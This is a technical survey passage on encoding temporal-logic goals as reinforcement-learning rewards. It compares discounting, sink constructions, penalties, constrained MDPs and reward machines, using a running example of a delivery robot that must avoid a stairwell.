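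When outcomes are random, raising γ can give the wrong action the higher expected return in more cases. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give an example with two actions. Action A leads to a loop that passes an accepting state every second step. Action B leads to an accepting state forever with probability α, and otherwise to a dead end. The expected returns are 1/(1 − γ²) for A and α/(1 − γ) for B, so B has the higher return whenever α is above 1/(1 + γ), although only A is certain to satisfy the goal. As γ approaches 1, this threshold falls to 1/2, so the range of α for which B is wrongly preferred grows to include every value between 1/2 and 1.

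At α = 0.6, any γ below 2/3 leads to action A, so Voloshin and colleagues are not quite right that no γ avoids the mistake for these values of α. But if a coin toss decides whether the robot faces this choice or the choice between five early visits and a visit every tenth step, no constant discount factor gets both right, because the first choice needs a γ below 2/3 and the second needs a γ above 0.975.

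### A sink behind every accepting transition

Hahn and colleagues published a repair in 2018. They mark transitions of the automaton as accepting instead of states, so for □◇c each step at the charger is an accepting transition. The construction changes the product MDP as follows:

1. Add a new state, the sink, where the run stops.
2. Choose a number ζ between 0 and 1. At each accepting transition, send the run to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, and otherwise let it continue as before.
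3. Give a reward of 1 for reaching the sink, with no other rewards and no discount.

A run with exactly n accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζⁿ, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1, however long the gaps between them. At ζ = 0.99, a run with five accepting transitions early on and none later scores 0.049, while a run with one every tenth step forever scores 1. Action A scores 1 and action B scores α, so the robot chooses A whatever ζ is.

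The remaining error comes from runs that visit the charger for a while and then stop visiting it, which violate the goal but still receive partial credit. Hahn and colleagues prove that every finite environment has a threshold ζ′ below 1 such that, for every ζ above it, the policies most likely to reach the sink also have the highest probability of satisfying the goal. If some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1, every ζ works, because only such policies reach the sink with certainty.

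They tested the construction with Q-learning on 21 small models with between 3 and 122 states. For each model, they used a model checker, a program with full access to the probabilities, to confirm the best probability of success that the learner had computed. But that probability was 1 in 19 of the 21 models, so in theory any ζ would have worked for them. The tests therefore give little evidence about how hard it is to find a good ζ when success is uncertain.

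### Letting time pass only at accepting states

The sink's reward is sparse. At ζ = 0.99, a run takes 100 accepting transitions on average before it receives its only reward. In 2020, Hahn, Perez and colleagues derived two denser rewards that rank policies in the same order (*Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*).

The first keeps the sink but gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition. Each of these has the same chance of ending the run, so the expected total is the probability of reaching the sink divided by 1 − ζ. The second removes the sink and gives 1 for the first accepting transition, ζ for the second, ζ² for the third and so on. These are the chances that the run would have lasted that long. A run with n accepting transitions then earns

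1 + ζ + ζ² + … + ζ^(n−1) = (1 − ζⁿ)/(1 − ζ).

Voloshin and colleagues use the same formula, with γ in place of ζ, and call it eventual discounting. Each visit to an accepting state gives a reward of 1 and multiplies all later rewards by γ. Other states give no reward and do not discount. At γ = 0.9, five early visits still earn 4.10, but a visit every tenth step forever now earns 10, the maximum.

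For a prohibition, eventual discounting works the same way as ordinary discounting. Every safe state is accepting in the automaton for □¬s, so the discount applies at every safe step, and the reward can still favour a policy that is certain to enter the stairwell eventually.

Voloshin and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every γ. The chosen policy's probability of satisfying the goal falls short of the best by at most

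2 · ln(1/γ) · O,

where O is the largest expected number of accepting visits on violating runs, over all policies. If O is 100, the shortfall is at most about 0.2 at γ = 0.999. If the agent may choose actions at random, O can be infinite even in a building with just a charger and a locked room. A robot that leaves the charger for good with probability ε at each step makes about 1/ε visits first, and ε can be as small as it likes. In a finite environment this is harmless, because some deterministic positional policy is optimal and there are only finitely many of those. For continuous environments, Voloshin and colleagues leave open which conditions keep O finite.

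Their experiments covered five tasks in four simulated settings, including a grid with a pursuing ghost and a driving simulator. Adding counterfactual experiences, as Toro Icarte and colleagues do for reward machines, clearly improved learning in all the settings except driving. Every agent used eventual discounting, so the experiments do not show whether it beats other discounts. Voloshin and colleagues judged the final policies by the paths they produced, since nobody knows how to compute the probability of success in continuous environments like these.

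### Two discount factors

Both repairs leave the discount at 1 between accepting states, which brings back a problem from safety goals without a discount: the equations for the values can have many solutions. If every estimate starts at 1, for example, Q-learning may never lower any of them. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* avoids this with two discount factors, both below 1:

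- An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and multiplies later rewards by γ_B.
- Any other state gives no reward and multiplies later rewards by γ.

The user has to move both factors toward 1, with γ approaching 1 fast enough that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0. Setting γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ) meets this condition. The paper proves that the expected return of each policy then tends to its probability of satisfying the goal. As in the sink construction, there is a threshold above which the optimal policies also maximize that probability.

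Under the condition on the two factors, a step spent waiting discounts later reward much less than a visit does. With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, a robot that visits the charger every tenth step scores 0.991. If it visits only every thousandth step, it scores about 0.50, though it still satisfies the goal with certainty. A 60% chance of staying on the charger forever would score higher than these rare visits. The two-discount threshold therefore also depends on how far apart the visits are.

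Hahn and colleagues relate the schemes by setting γ_B = ζγ. The factor ζ then makes the reward match the goal, and the ordinary discount γ, applied at every step, only makes the learning algorithm converge.

The table compares three kinds of behaviour under each scheme. Only a scheme that gives the middle column the highest score chooses correctly.

| Score | Five early visits, then none | A visit every tenth step forever | Always at the charger with probability 0.6, otherwise never |
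|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of satisfying □◇c | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Reward of 1 per visit, γ = 0.9 | 4.10 | 1.54 | 6 |
| Reward of 1 per visit, γ = 0.99 | 4.90 | 10.5 | 60 |
| Sink, ζ = 0.99 | 0.049 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Eventual discounting, γ = 0.99 | 4.90 | 100 | 60 |
| Two discounts, γ_B = 0.99, γ = 0.99999 | 0.049 | 0.991 | 0.6 |

*Control Synthesis* tested its scheme at the settings in the last row, with 100,000 episodes of Q-learning on two grids where the robot slips sideways one time in five. On one grid, the robot learned to take a longer route with no risk of entering an unsafe cell instead of a shortcut with a 20% risk. On the other, it had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, and to fetch an adult whenever it woke the baby. The robot learned this whole routine, for which the automaton has 47 states and the product has 940.

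### How high the parameter has to be

The threshold for the sink construction follows from a short calculation. Let a be a policy's probability of satisfying the goal, and f the expected number of accepting transitions before its run settles into a set of states that it never leaves. Since 1 − ζⁿ is at most n·(1 − ζ), partial credit adds at most (1 − ζ)·f, so

a ≤ score ≤ a + (1 − ζ)·f.

Let f_max be the largest value of f over all positional policies and states, and let δ be the gap between the best probability of success and the next best. If (1 − ζ)·f_max is below δ, partial credit can't make a worse policy score higher than the best one.

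Suppose the robot can try to reach a charger in a distant room. It succeeds with probability 0.9 and can then stay there forever, but otherwise it gets locked out before its first visit. Alternatively, it can use a charger on the landing, where after each step it falls down the stairs for good with probability ε. The landing gives it 1/ε visits on average, but it satisfies the goal with probability 0. Its score is

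(1 − ζ)/(1 − (1 − ε)·ζ),

which is above 0.9 whenever ζ is below 1/(1 + 9ε). For ε = 0.01, the robot chooses the landing at any ζ below 0.917. For ε = 0.000001, it does so at any ζ below 0.999991. The general bound is stricter than necessary here, since with f_max = 100 and δ = 0.9 it asks for a ζ above 0.991.

An owner who knows all the probabilities can compute f_max and δ, but could also compute the best policy directly. With partial knowledge, the owner can get only crude bounds. If the product has n states and every non-zero probability is at least p, each run has a chance of at least pⁿ of settling within any n steps, so f_max is at most n/pⁿ. For 10 states and p = 0.1, this bound is 10¹¹. The owner also needs a lower bound on δ, for example from a known bound on the denominators of the probabilities.

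Without such knowledge, no value of ζ is safe, because each one fails when ε is small enough. Interacting with the environment doesn't solve this either, since *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* proves that finitely many interactions cannot guarantee a near-optimal policy for goals like □◇c.

### What a bad setting looks like

One of the 21 models of Hahn and colleagues shows what happens when ζ is too low. The agent chooses between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions throughout but ends in a loop without any, and the second has none until its final loop, which is accepting. The second chain always succeeds, so in theory every ζ works. But at low values of ζ, Q-learning gave both chains the same value, because many accepting transitions are worth almost as much as an infinite number. At ζ = 0.5, for example, twenty are worth within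 a millionth of 1. The resulting policy chose between the chains at random and succeeded half the time. As ζ rose, the probability of success jumped to 1.

If ζ is too high, the agent hardly ever sees a reward. At ζ = 0.9999, an 80-step episode has at most a 0.8% chance of reaching the sink. The denser rewards avoid this, but the agent still has to find an accepting state by chance before it can learn anything.

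A policy that eventually fails can still score well if ζ is too low. At ζ = 0.99, a robot on a landing with ε = 0.0001 scores 0.99, although it is certain to fall eventually. Scoring the same policy again at a higher ζ can expose the problem. Runs that stop visiting the charger then earn less credit, while successful runs earn the same, so a drop in the score shows that some runs fail. In the two-chain model, the estimated score of the bad chain fell to its true value of 0 by ζ = 0.9999. This check can still miss a failure too rare to occur during testing.

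### Why rewards from a Rabin automaton fail

These schemes all use Büchi automata. The first attempt to learn omega-regular goals without a model, by Sadigh and colleagues in 2014, used deterministic Rabin automata. They built a separate reward from each of the automaton's pairs (B, G), with a penalty for B, which the run may visit only finitely often, and a positive reward for G, which it must visit infinitely often. They claimed that one of these rewards would always lead to the right policy.

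Hahn and colleagues refuted this with an example of four rooms in a square, adapted here to the robot. The robot starts in one corner, the two neighbouring corners are parking bays, and the opposite corner is the stairwell. It can rest or move to one of the two adjacent rooms at random. The goal is to park for good in either bay and never enter the stairwell. Moving once and then resting achieves this with certainty. But each pair of the automaton covers only one bay. Under the reward for the first bay, a robot that lands in the second bay earns nothing by resting, so it moves on and risks entering the stairwell. If both moves are equally likely, it ends up in the first bay with probability 2/3. The reward for the second bay has the same flaw.

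Combining the pairs differently does not help. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) prove in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* that no discounted or average reward based only on the automaton's own transitions works for Rabin automata in general. To work, the reward must rank policies as the goal does, apart from an arbitrarily small margin.

The goal "eventually stop visiting desk 1, or eventually stop visiting desk 2" illustrates their argument. A Rabin automaton for this goal only needs to remember the robot's latest location. From a room between the desks, always going to desk 1 satisfies the goal, and so does always going to desk 2. If both policies are optimal for a discounted or average reward, both actions are optimal in that room, so choosing between them by coin toss each time is optimal too. But the robot would then visit both desks infinitely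 often, which violates the goal.

A reward could escape this argument by slightly preferring one desk, but it would then fail elsewhere. Let V₁ and V₂ be the discounted returns of visiting only desk 1 and only desk 2. Alternating between the desks has a return between V₁ and V₂, because it earns the same rewards in turn. Now consider two choices:

- The robot can visit only desk 1 for certain, or take a gamble that leads to visiting only desk 2 with probability 0.9 and to alternating forever with probability 0.1. The certain option is better for the goal, but the reward favours it only if V₁ is above V₂.
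- The second choice is the same with the desks swapped, so the reward favours the certain option only if V₂ is above V₁.

In a building where a coin toss decides which choice the robot faces, every such reward gets at least one of the choices wrong, whatever the discount factor.

Converting a Rabin automaton into a parity automaton removes the obstacle, because parity automata do have a suitable reward, according to the 2022 paper. A parity automaton gives each state a number and accepts or rejects a run based on the largest number that occurs infinitely often. The conversion adds memory and can multiply the number of states by a factorial factor.

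### Automata that are good for MDPs

A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton supplies the missing memory through its jump. For the two desks, it can jump to a part that means "no more visits to desk 1" or to one that means "no more visits to desk 2". Each jump becomes an extra action for the robot in the product MDP. After the jump, the automaton's state records which desk the robot has given up, and visiting that desk leads to a dead state. A wrong jump ruins the rest of the episode, but the robot can choose differently in the next one.

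Not every nondeterministic Büchi automaton allows this. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, give an automaton that accepts every sequence of two letters but has to guess each letter in advance. If a fair coin produces the letters, the goal holds with probability 1, yet the automaton accepts with probability 0 whatever the agent guesses. They call an automaton good for MDPs if this never happens, so that in every finite MDP

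the best probability of acceptance in the product = the best probability of satisfying the goal.

Deterministic automata always have this property, because they have no nondeterministic choices. The usual limit-deterministic automata have it too, because the agent can delay its jump. Under a policy with finite memory, a finite environment settles with probability 1 into a set of states that it keeps revisiting. From then on, the agent can tell which events will recur and which jump is right.

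The agent may still have to pick that jump from a list whose length can be exponential in the size of the original Büchi automaton. Hahn and colleagues therefore construct "slim" automata, which offer at most two options at a time. They argue that learners benefit from automata with fewer ways to go wrong and more ways to recover, and their experiments support this.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

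Limit-deterministic Büchi automata are now a common choice for learning from LTL. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) prefers them partly because a Rabin automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which enlarges the product. Much recent work trains a single agent to follow many LTL instructions. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) extracts sequences of subgoals from the automaton and feeds them to the agent's neural network. *PlatoLTL* (2026) also builds on these automata, while *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) takes its subgoals from ordinary nondeterministic Büchi automata.

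The two-discount scheme is still in use, and its main practical difficulty is that rewards are rare. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) illustrates this with a car that has to brake and stop in a parking area without first touching the grass. The car succeeds if its deceleration is between 2.5 and 5 m/s² and fails otherwise. Away from those limits, a small change in braking barely changes the return, so the learner gets little guidance.

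The remedy is to replace true-or-false labels with probabilities during training. For example, the probability that the car is in the parking area changes smoothly with the car's position. The automaton's state also becomes a set of probabilities, and the learner uses a simulator that can compute derivatives to find how each action would change the return.

They tested this on a cart with a pole and on three robots with legs, using goals that combined a speed or height limit, a recurring condition and a sequence of targets. In the cart task, the automaton had three states with 64 transitions each, and only one of these transitions gave a reward. Two learners that used the derivatives scored above 0.8 within 20 million steps. Of the two standard algorithms, SAC learned nothing useful in any of its five runs of 100 million steps, and PPO failed in one of five. With the original true-or-false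 labels, the derivative-based learners did much worse than they had with blurred labels, and mostly worse than the standard algorithms, so the gain came mainly from the blurring.

Bozkurt and colleagues use these scores as a proxy for the probability of satisfying the goal. A policy that keeps up its visits for a long time and then fails can also score high, as with the robot on the landing.

Other researchers have dropped discounting for such goals and learn from the long-run average reward instead. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) report in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that this approach was more effective than competing discounted methods on tasks that never reset.

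## Putting a prohibition and a task into one number

The robot's owner usually wants it to make a delivery and stay out of the stairwell, which is the goal ◇d ∧ □¬s. This formula requires both parts, so a run that enters the stairwell fails however well the robot does the task. But if each part has its own reward, the discounted return adds them up, and a fast delivery can make up for a risk of entering the stairwell.

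### What a fast delivery can buy

Suppose a delivery earns 1 and the first step in the stairwell costs K, with γ = 0.9. The robot has two routes:

- The shortcut delivers at step 1, but with probability ε the robot also enters the stairwell at that step.
- The safe route delivers at step 10 and never goes near the stairs.

The shortcut has an expected return of 0.9 − 0.9·ε·K, and the safe route has a return of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349. The safe route has the higher return only if

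K > (1 − 0.9⁹)/ε ≈ 0.613/ε.

K must exceed 61 for ε = 0.01 and 613 for ε = 0.001. A smaller risk requires a larger penalty because the expected penalty shrinks with ε, while the value of saving nine steps stays the same. Raising γ to 0.99 lowers the threshold to about 0.086/ε but doesn't remove it.

Even without a discount, adding two rewards is different from joining two requirements with "and":

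| What happens on the run | Score under "and" | Sum of the two rewards, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| delivers and stays out of the stairwell | 1 | 1 |
| delivers but enters the stairwell | 0 | 1 − K |
| does neither | 0 | 0 |
| enters the stairwell and never delivers | 0 | −K |

In the sum, entering the stairwell always subtracts K. Under "and", it lowers the value by 1 on a run with a delivery and by 0 on a run without one, so no K makes the two columns equal.

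A reward machine can match the "and" column if there is no discount. It gives 1 for the first delivery if the robot has not yet entered the stairwell, and −1 if the robot enters later. With γ = 0.9, the −1 is discounted more because it comes later, so it doesn't fully cancel the 1. A robot that delivers at step 1 and enters the stairwell at step 10 gets a return of 0.9 − 0.349 ≈ 0.55.

### How large the penalty has to be

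No finite K works in every environment. For any K above 0 and any γ below 1, the building with the two routes above is a counterexample if the shortcut's risk ε is below (1 − γ⁹)/K. The shortcut then has the higher return, even though the safe route is certain to satisfy the whole goal.

A large enough K exists when the environment is known and finite and some policy is certain to stay out of the stairwell. For a policy π, let D(π) be the expected discounted reward for the delivery, which lies between 0 and 1. Let S(π) be E[γ^T], where T is the first step in the stairwell. The expected return is D(π) − K·S(π).

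1. The environment and the reward machine together have finitely many deterministic positional policies. Let m be the smallest value of S above 0 among them. If there is no such value, all of these policies are safe.
2. Choose K > 1/m. Each of these policies that risks the stairwell then has a return of at most 1 − K·m, which is below 0.
3. Some deterministic positional policy minimises S, and the minimum is 0. Its return is at least 0, so none of the risky policies is optimal.
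4. The discounted visits of any other optimal policy are an average of the visits of optimal deterministic positional policies, so its S is 0 too.

The optimal policies therefore never enter the stairwell, and among such policies they earn the highest discounted delivery reward. They may still attempt a fast delivery that could fail instead of a slow one that is certain to succeed. If some policy is certain to satisfy both parts of the goal, the owner can avoid this by first choosing γ close enough to 1 and then choosing K for that γ. If every policy risks entering the stairwell, a very large K makes the robot minimise E[γ^T], which can favour a policy that is certain to enter it, but late.

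K also has to be larger if the violation comes long after the mistake that causes it. For example, a speeding car may be unable to avoid a pedestrian well before it hits them. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, analyse this case for systems without chance. They assume that a violation follows within H steps of any such mistake, and that the agent then pays a penalty p at every step forever. After a mistake, the agent can earn at most r_max per step for H steps before the penalties start. If it stays safe, it earns at least r_min per step forever. Comparing the two gives a sufficient penalty:

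p > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, p must exceed about 1.9 for H = 10 and about 37,600 for H = 100. Thomas and colleagues used the formula in a learning algorithm that plans ten steps ahead, and tested the algorithm on four simulated robots. The algorithm had far fewer safety violations than several other safe-learning methods, with comparable task performance.

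The size of the penalty needed also depends on how the task is rewarded. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to hold a particular orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. A penalty of 1 was enough when only the exact target state earned a reward. The penalty had to be 111 when the satellite earned a reward for being near the right height at any speed, because some of the rewarded states led inevitably to failure. They recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain, so that discounting shrinks the penalty less.

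In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) study tasks that end and have no discount. Their sufficient penalty is the range of the rewards multiplied by L/g, where L is the longest expected time to the end under any policy and g is the smallest difference between two policies' chances of ending safely. For rewards between −1 and 0, L = 10 and g = 0.001, the penalty is 10,000. They also claim that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, but this is not true in general. If a safe exit earns 1 and an equally close unsafe exit earns −0.5, the agent chooses the safe one, although the formula gives a penalty of 1.

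An owner can't simply choose an enormous K, because large penalties slow learning. In a grid with lava and random slips, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that small penalties led to more failures and large ones to longer training. Their algorithm therefore estimates the penalty during training from the highest and lowest values the agent has seen so far.

### Ranking policies by several rewards

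A designer can also give the delivery and the stairwell separate rewards and use a rule that ranks policies by the two returns. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. Since returns are linear in the discounted visits, a new return that depends only on the original returns must be a linear function of them.

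They apply this to four rules:

| Rule | A single reward is enough only if |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic: compare the first return, and use later ones only to break ties | all rewards that matter rank policies the same way or in exactly reverse order |
| Compare the lowest of the returns | one return is never above the others under any policy |
| Count how many returns reach their thresholds | no threshold separates any two policies |
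| Reach a threshold on the first return, then maximise the second | the two rewards rank policies the same way, no policy exceeds the threshold, or every policy reaches it |

The second rule has another exception, which they overlook. If all the rewards rank policies the same way, any one of them is enough.

The lexicographic result is consistent with the proof that a finite K is enough in a known building, because Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, while K only has to make the right policies optimal. Suppose the prohibition comes first, ε = 0.01 and K = 1,000. One robot waits forever. Another takes the shortcut with probability δ and the safe route otherwise. The lexicographic rule ranks the waiting robot higher for every δ above 0, because waiting carries no risk. The sum ranks the second robot higher whenever δ is below about 0.04. This difference could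 matter if training stops before the agent has found an optimal policy.

### Keeping the prohibition as a constraint

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises one return while keeping others above or below given thresholds. The owner then specifies an acceptable level of risk instead of a penalty for violations.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and the owner accepts at most a 0.5% chance of entering the stairwell. The best policy is to choose the shortcut randomly half the time, which gives a delivery return of about 0.62. The only deterministic policy within the limit is the safe route, with a return of 0.35. No single penalty K makes the random policy the only optimal one. The robot always takes the shortcut if K is below about 61.3 and always takes the safe route if K is above it. At the threshold, every mixture of the two routes is optimal, including mixtures that break the limit.

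*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but in a constrained MDP every deterministic policy can be worse than the best random one. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls merging the rewards with fixed weights the "scalarization fallacy", but notes that it works when a threshold is close to the highest or lowest possible value. A strict prohibition is such a case. Massiani and colleagues point out that, with a risk limit of zero, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP restricted to the states from which the agent can still avoid failure.

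If the policy may be random, the constrained problem for a known environment is a linear program. Some owners may want a deterministic policy because its behaviour is easier to reproduce and explain. But even checking whether a deterministic policy can meet the constraints is NP-hard, according to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses weights that change while the agent acts. In its example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another region. With fixed weights, the agent either neglects a region or has no reason to prefer one policy to another. The method raises a region's weight when the agent is behind on its visits there and lowers it when the agent is ahead. The weights become part of the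 agent's state, so they keep track of which visits it still needs to make. In a test with four regions, all 100 runs met every requirement.

For a prohibition, a limit above 0 on the discounted quantity E[γ^T] still allows policies that are certain to fail late.

### Putting the prohibition first

A lexicographic order gives the prohibition absolute priority. Shakerinava and colleagues derive such an order by dropping the continuity axiom for catastrophes. The agent then needs two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward, and compares policies by expected reward only when they are equally likely to stay safe. Unlike in constrained MDPs, optimal policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward.

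Absolute priority is different from "and", as a second building shows. It has no safe route, so the robot can only take the shortcut or stay where it is. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the rules choose as follows:

| Rule | Shortcut or safe route | Shortcut or no delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of ◇d ∧ □¬s | safe route | shortcut |
| Sum with K = 50 | shortcut | shortcut |
| Sum with K = 80 | safe route | shortcut |
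| Sum with K = 200 | safe route | no delivery |
| At most a 0.5% chance of entering the stairwell | each half the time | each half the time |
| Prohibition first | safe route | no delivery |

The sum agrees with "and" in both buildings only if K is between about 61 and 100. For ε = 0.001, the range is about 613 to 1,000. The two ranges don't overlap, so an owner who knows only that ε is one of these two values can't choose a K that works for both. If the prohibition comes first, a K above 1,000 works for both values.

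An owner who gives the prohibition absolute priority has to accept that a one-in-a-billion difference in risk outweighs any number of deliveries. In practice, a learner has only estimates of the risk, and these are rarely exactly equal, so the second number might never be used. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm that allows each objective some slack.

### Omega-regular reward machines

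*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* gives an omega-regular condition priority over a discounted reward. The owner can put ◇d ∧ □¬s into the condition, where the "and" keeps its logical meaning, and use the reward only for preferences among good policies. In one of the paper's examples, the condition requires a robot to bring both mail and coffee to an office, and the reward encourages it to fetch the mail first so that the coffee stays hot.

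If the owner knows the environment, two linear programs solve the problem. The first finds the highest probability of satisfying the condition from each state. The owner then deletes every action that would lower this probability, and the second program maximises the discounted return with the remaining actions. The resulting policy may postpone satisfying the condition forever. The robot therefore follows it only until later rewards are negligible, then switches to a policy that satisfies the condition.

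For an unknown environment, the paper builds a new MDP with two phases and no discount:

1. In the first phase, the robot earns the machine's ordinary rewards. After each step, it moves to the second phase with probability 1 − λ, where λ is the owner's discount factor. Because a random end works like a discount, its expected total there equals the discounted return.
2. In the second phase, ordinary rewards stop. Each accepting transition ends the run with probability 1 − ζ and then pays a large reward f, as in the sink construction for Büchi automata.

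For ζ close to 1, the best expected total is close to

(the discounted return) + f · (the probability of satisfying the condition).

This is again a weighted sum, and f plays a similar role to K. The paper proves that every environment has a value of f above which the condition takes priority, if ζ is then set close enough to 1. The required f grows as the gap between the best and next-best probabilities of success shrinks. In the example with the shortcut and the safe route, with a reward of 1 for the delivery, f must exceed about 55 for ε = 0.01 and 551 for ε = 0.001.

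The construction still has an advantage over a discounted penalty. Even if every policy carries some risk, a large enough f leads to the highest probability of satisfying the condition, because the second phase doesn't discount late violations.

The paper reports tests of the construction with Q-learning on nine models with 6 to 1,254 product states, all with λ = 0.99. The default f was 10, but one model with six states used 500. The learned values matched those from the linear programs in every case, and training took less than three minutes. The experimenters set f and ζ by hand and could check the results against a known model, so the tests don't show how to choose these values without one.

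Kazemi and colleagues later gave an omega-regular condition priority over a long-run average reward instead of a discounted one. Their result covers absolute liveness conditions, meaning that any run that satisfies the condition still does so after any finite sequence of steps is added to its start. Returning to the charger infinitely often is such a condition, but a prohibition on entering the stairwell is not, because the added steps could include one in the stairwell.

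## Replacing the discounted sum with a long-run average

A discounted sum makes late steps nearly worthless, so an obvious remedy is to give every step the same weight. The limit-average reward of a policy π is its expected reward per step in the long run:

J_avg(π) = lim inf E[(r0 + r1 + … + r(t−1)) / t] as t → ∞.

The lim inf is the lowest value that the averages keep coming back to, which matters only if they never converge. With this score, reward machines can express every omega-regular goal. However, the designer needs a different machine for each set of states and actions, and a learner may never detect that it has found the best policy.

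No finite stretch of behaviour affects the long-run average. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step at the charger. Its average is 0 if it makes five early visits and then stops, and 0.1 if it visits every tenth step forever. The discounted return at γ = 0.9 ranked these two behaviours in the opposite order.

Unlike the discounted sum, the average is also discontinuous, since two runs that agree for a million steps can have averages of 0 and 1. This lets it express goals about the distant future but makes learning harder. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* notes that a small change in the policy can change the average drastically, which can make gradient-based methods inefficient.

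### Exact scores for "eventually" and "never"

Alur and colleagues give a two-state reward machine for ◇d, "eventually deliver". It starts in "waiting", where each step earns 0, and moves to "done" at the first delivery. From then on, every step earns 1. If T is the step of the first delivery, the expected reward at step i is Pr(T ≤ i). As i grows, this rises to the probability that a delivery ever happens, and the expected average reward per step approaches the same value. The limit-average reward therefore equals the probability of satisfying the goal, for every policy in every environment.

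With this machine, the robot correctly chooses the slow lift, which scores 1, over a ramp that works one time in ten, which scores 0.1. No discounted reward leads the robot to choose correctly for all probabilities.

For □¬s, "never enter the stairwell", the designer replaces each reward r with 1 − r. The robot then earns 1 per step until it first enters the stairwell, and 0 forever after. Staying in the hallway, with a 1% risk per step, scores 0, while crossing the landing, with a single 10% risk, scores 0.9.

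A reward machine with three states is enough for the combined goal ◇d ∧ □¬s. It gives a reward of 1 per step only when the robot has already made a delivery and has never entered the stairwell, so there is no penalty K to choose. This works for every obligation property, because each one can be recognised by a deterministic automaton whose runs all eventually stay among states that are all accepting or all rejecting.

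These rewards don't favor faster delivery. A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of delivering at each step scores as high as one that goes straight to the desk.

### No single machine for "infinitely often"

Recurrence goals are harder. A reward of 1 per charger visit measures how frequent the visits are, while □◇c requires only that they never stop. Memory helps a little. For example, a machine could give 1 for ten steps in a row, starting with each visit:

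| Long-run score | Five early visits, then none | Every tenth step | Every hundredth step | Always at the charger with probability 0.6, otherwise never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of satisfying □◇c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 per visit | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| 1 for ten steps from each visit | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The ten-step machine is right about visits every tenth step but still ranks visits every hundredth step below the gamble. A machine that gives rewards for longer after each visit has the same problem with rarer visits. Alur and colleagues prove that any machine that reads only labels must fail for □◇b in some environment:

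1. If b holds at every step, the machine ends up going round a cycle of its states. Call this a busy cycle, and call a cycle that it goes round while b never holds an idle cycle. Every busy cycle must have a higher average reward than every idle one, because an environment could offer the agent a simple choice between the two. There are finitely many cycles, so the difference is always at least some ε > 0.
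2. The machine has an idle cycle with a detour that starts with b and leads back to the cycle. Such a cycle exists in any group of connected states that the machine cannot leave.
3. Let the machine go round the idle cycle m times, take the detour, and repeat this forever. Then b happens infinitely often. But if m is large enough, the average is within ε/2 of the idle cycle's, so it is at least ε/2 below that of any busy cycle.
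4. Now offer the agent a choice between this run for certain and a gamble that leads to a busy cycle with probability p and otherwise to a dead end without b. If p is just below 1, the gamble has the higher average, although only the other option is certain to satisfy the goal.

### Markov rewards and the petrol station

Rewards without memory fail even in a known, deterministic environment. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, a car can stay where it is or drive to a petrol station and come back, and the goal is to visit the station exactly once. After its one visit, the car stays put forever, so its long-run average reward is the reward for one step of staying put. A car that never visits the station has the same average. So if the first car's policy is optimal, the second's is too, even though it violates the goal.

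A reward machine solves this with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one visit. It gives a reward of 1 for each step in the "one visit" state and 0 in the others.

The car needs memory to satisfy its goal, but Markov rewards can also fail when a positional policy is enough. The paper proves this with an example that works as follows for the robot and □◇c:

- The robot can wait in the hallway, where at each step there is some chance that a porter carries it to a charger and back.
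- It can instead set off for a distant charger. It gets there with probability p and can then stay forever, but otherwise it gets locked out.

If the porter never comes and p = 1, only the distant charger satisfies the goal, so the reward per step must be higher there than while waiting. Now suppose the porter comes very rarely and p is slightly below 1. The averages barely change, so the robot still sets off for the distant charger, although waiting would now satisfy the goal with certainty.

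### Rewarding one good loop

To fix this, the reward for waiting has to depend on whether the porter ever comes. The paper first assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. It then builds a reward machine for any omega-regular goal:

1. Combine the environment with a deterministic Rabin automaton for the goal.
2. Find the end components of this product. An end component is a set of states, with a list of allowed actions for each, in which the agent can stay forever and can get from any state to any other. With probability 1, every run eventually settles into an end component and keeps visiting all of its states.
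3. Keep the accepting end components. For at least one of the automaton's pairs (B, G), these contain a state in G and no state in B.
4. Inside each of these, find a simple accepting end component, which allows only one action in each state.
5. Give a reward of 1 per step while the agent is in one of the chosen simple components and takes the allowed action. After the first deviation, give 0 forever.

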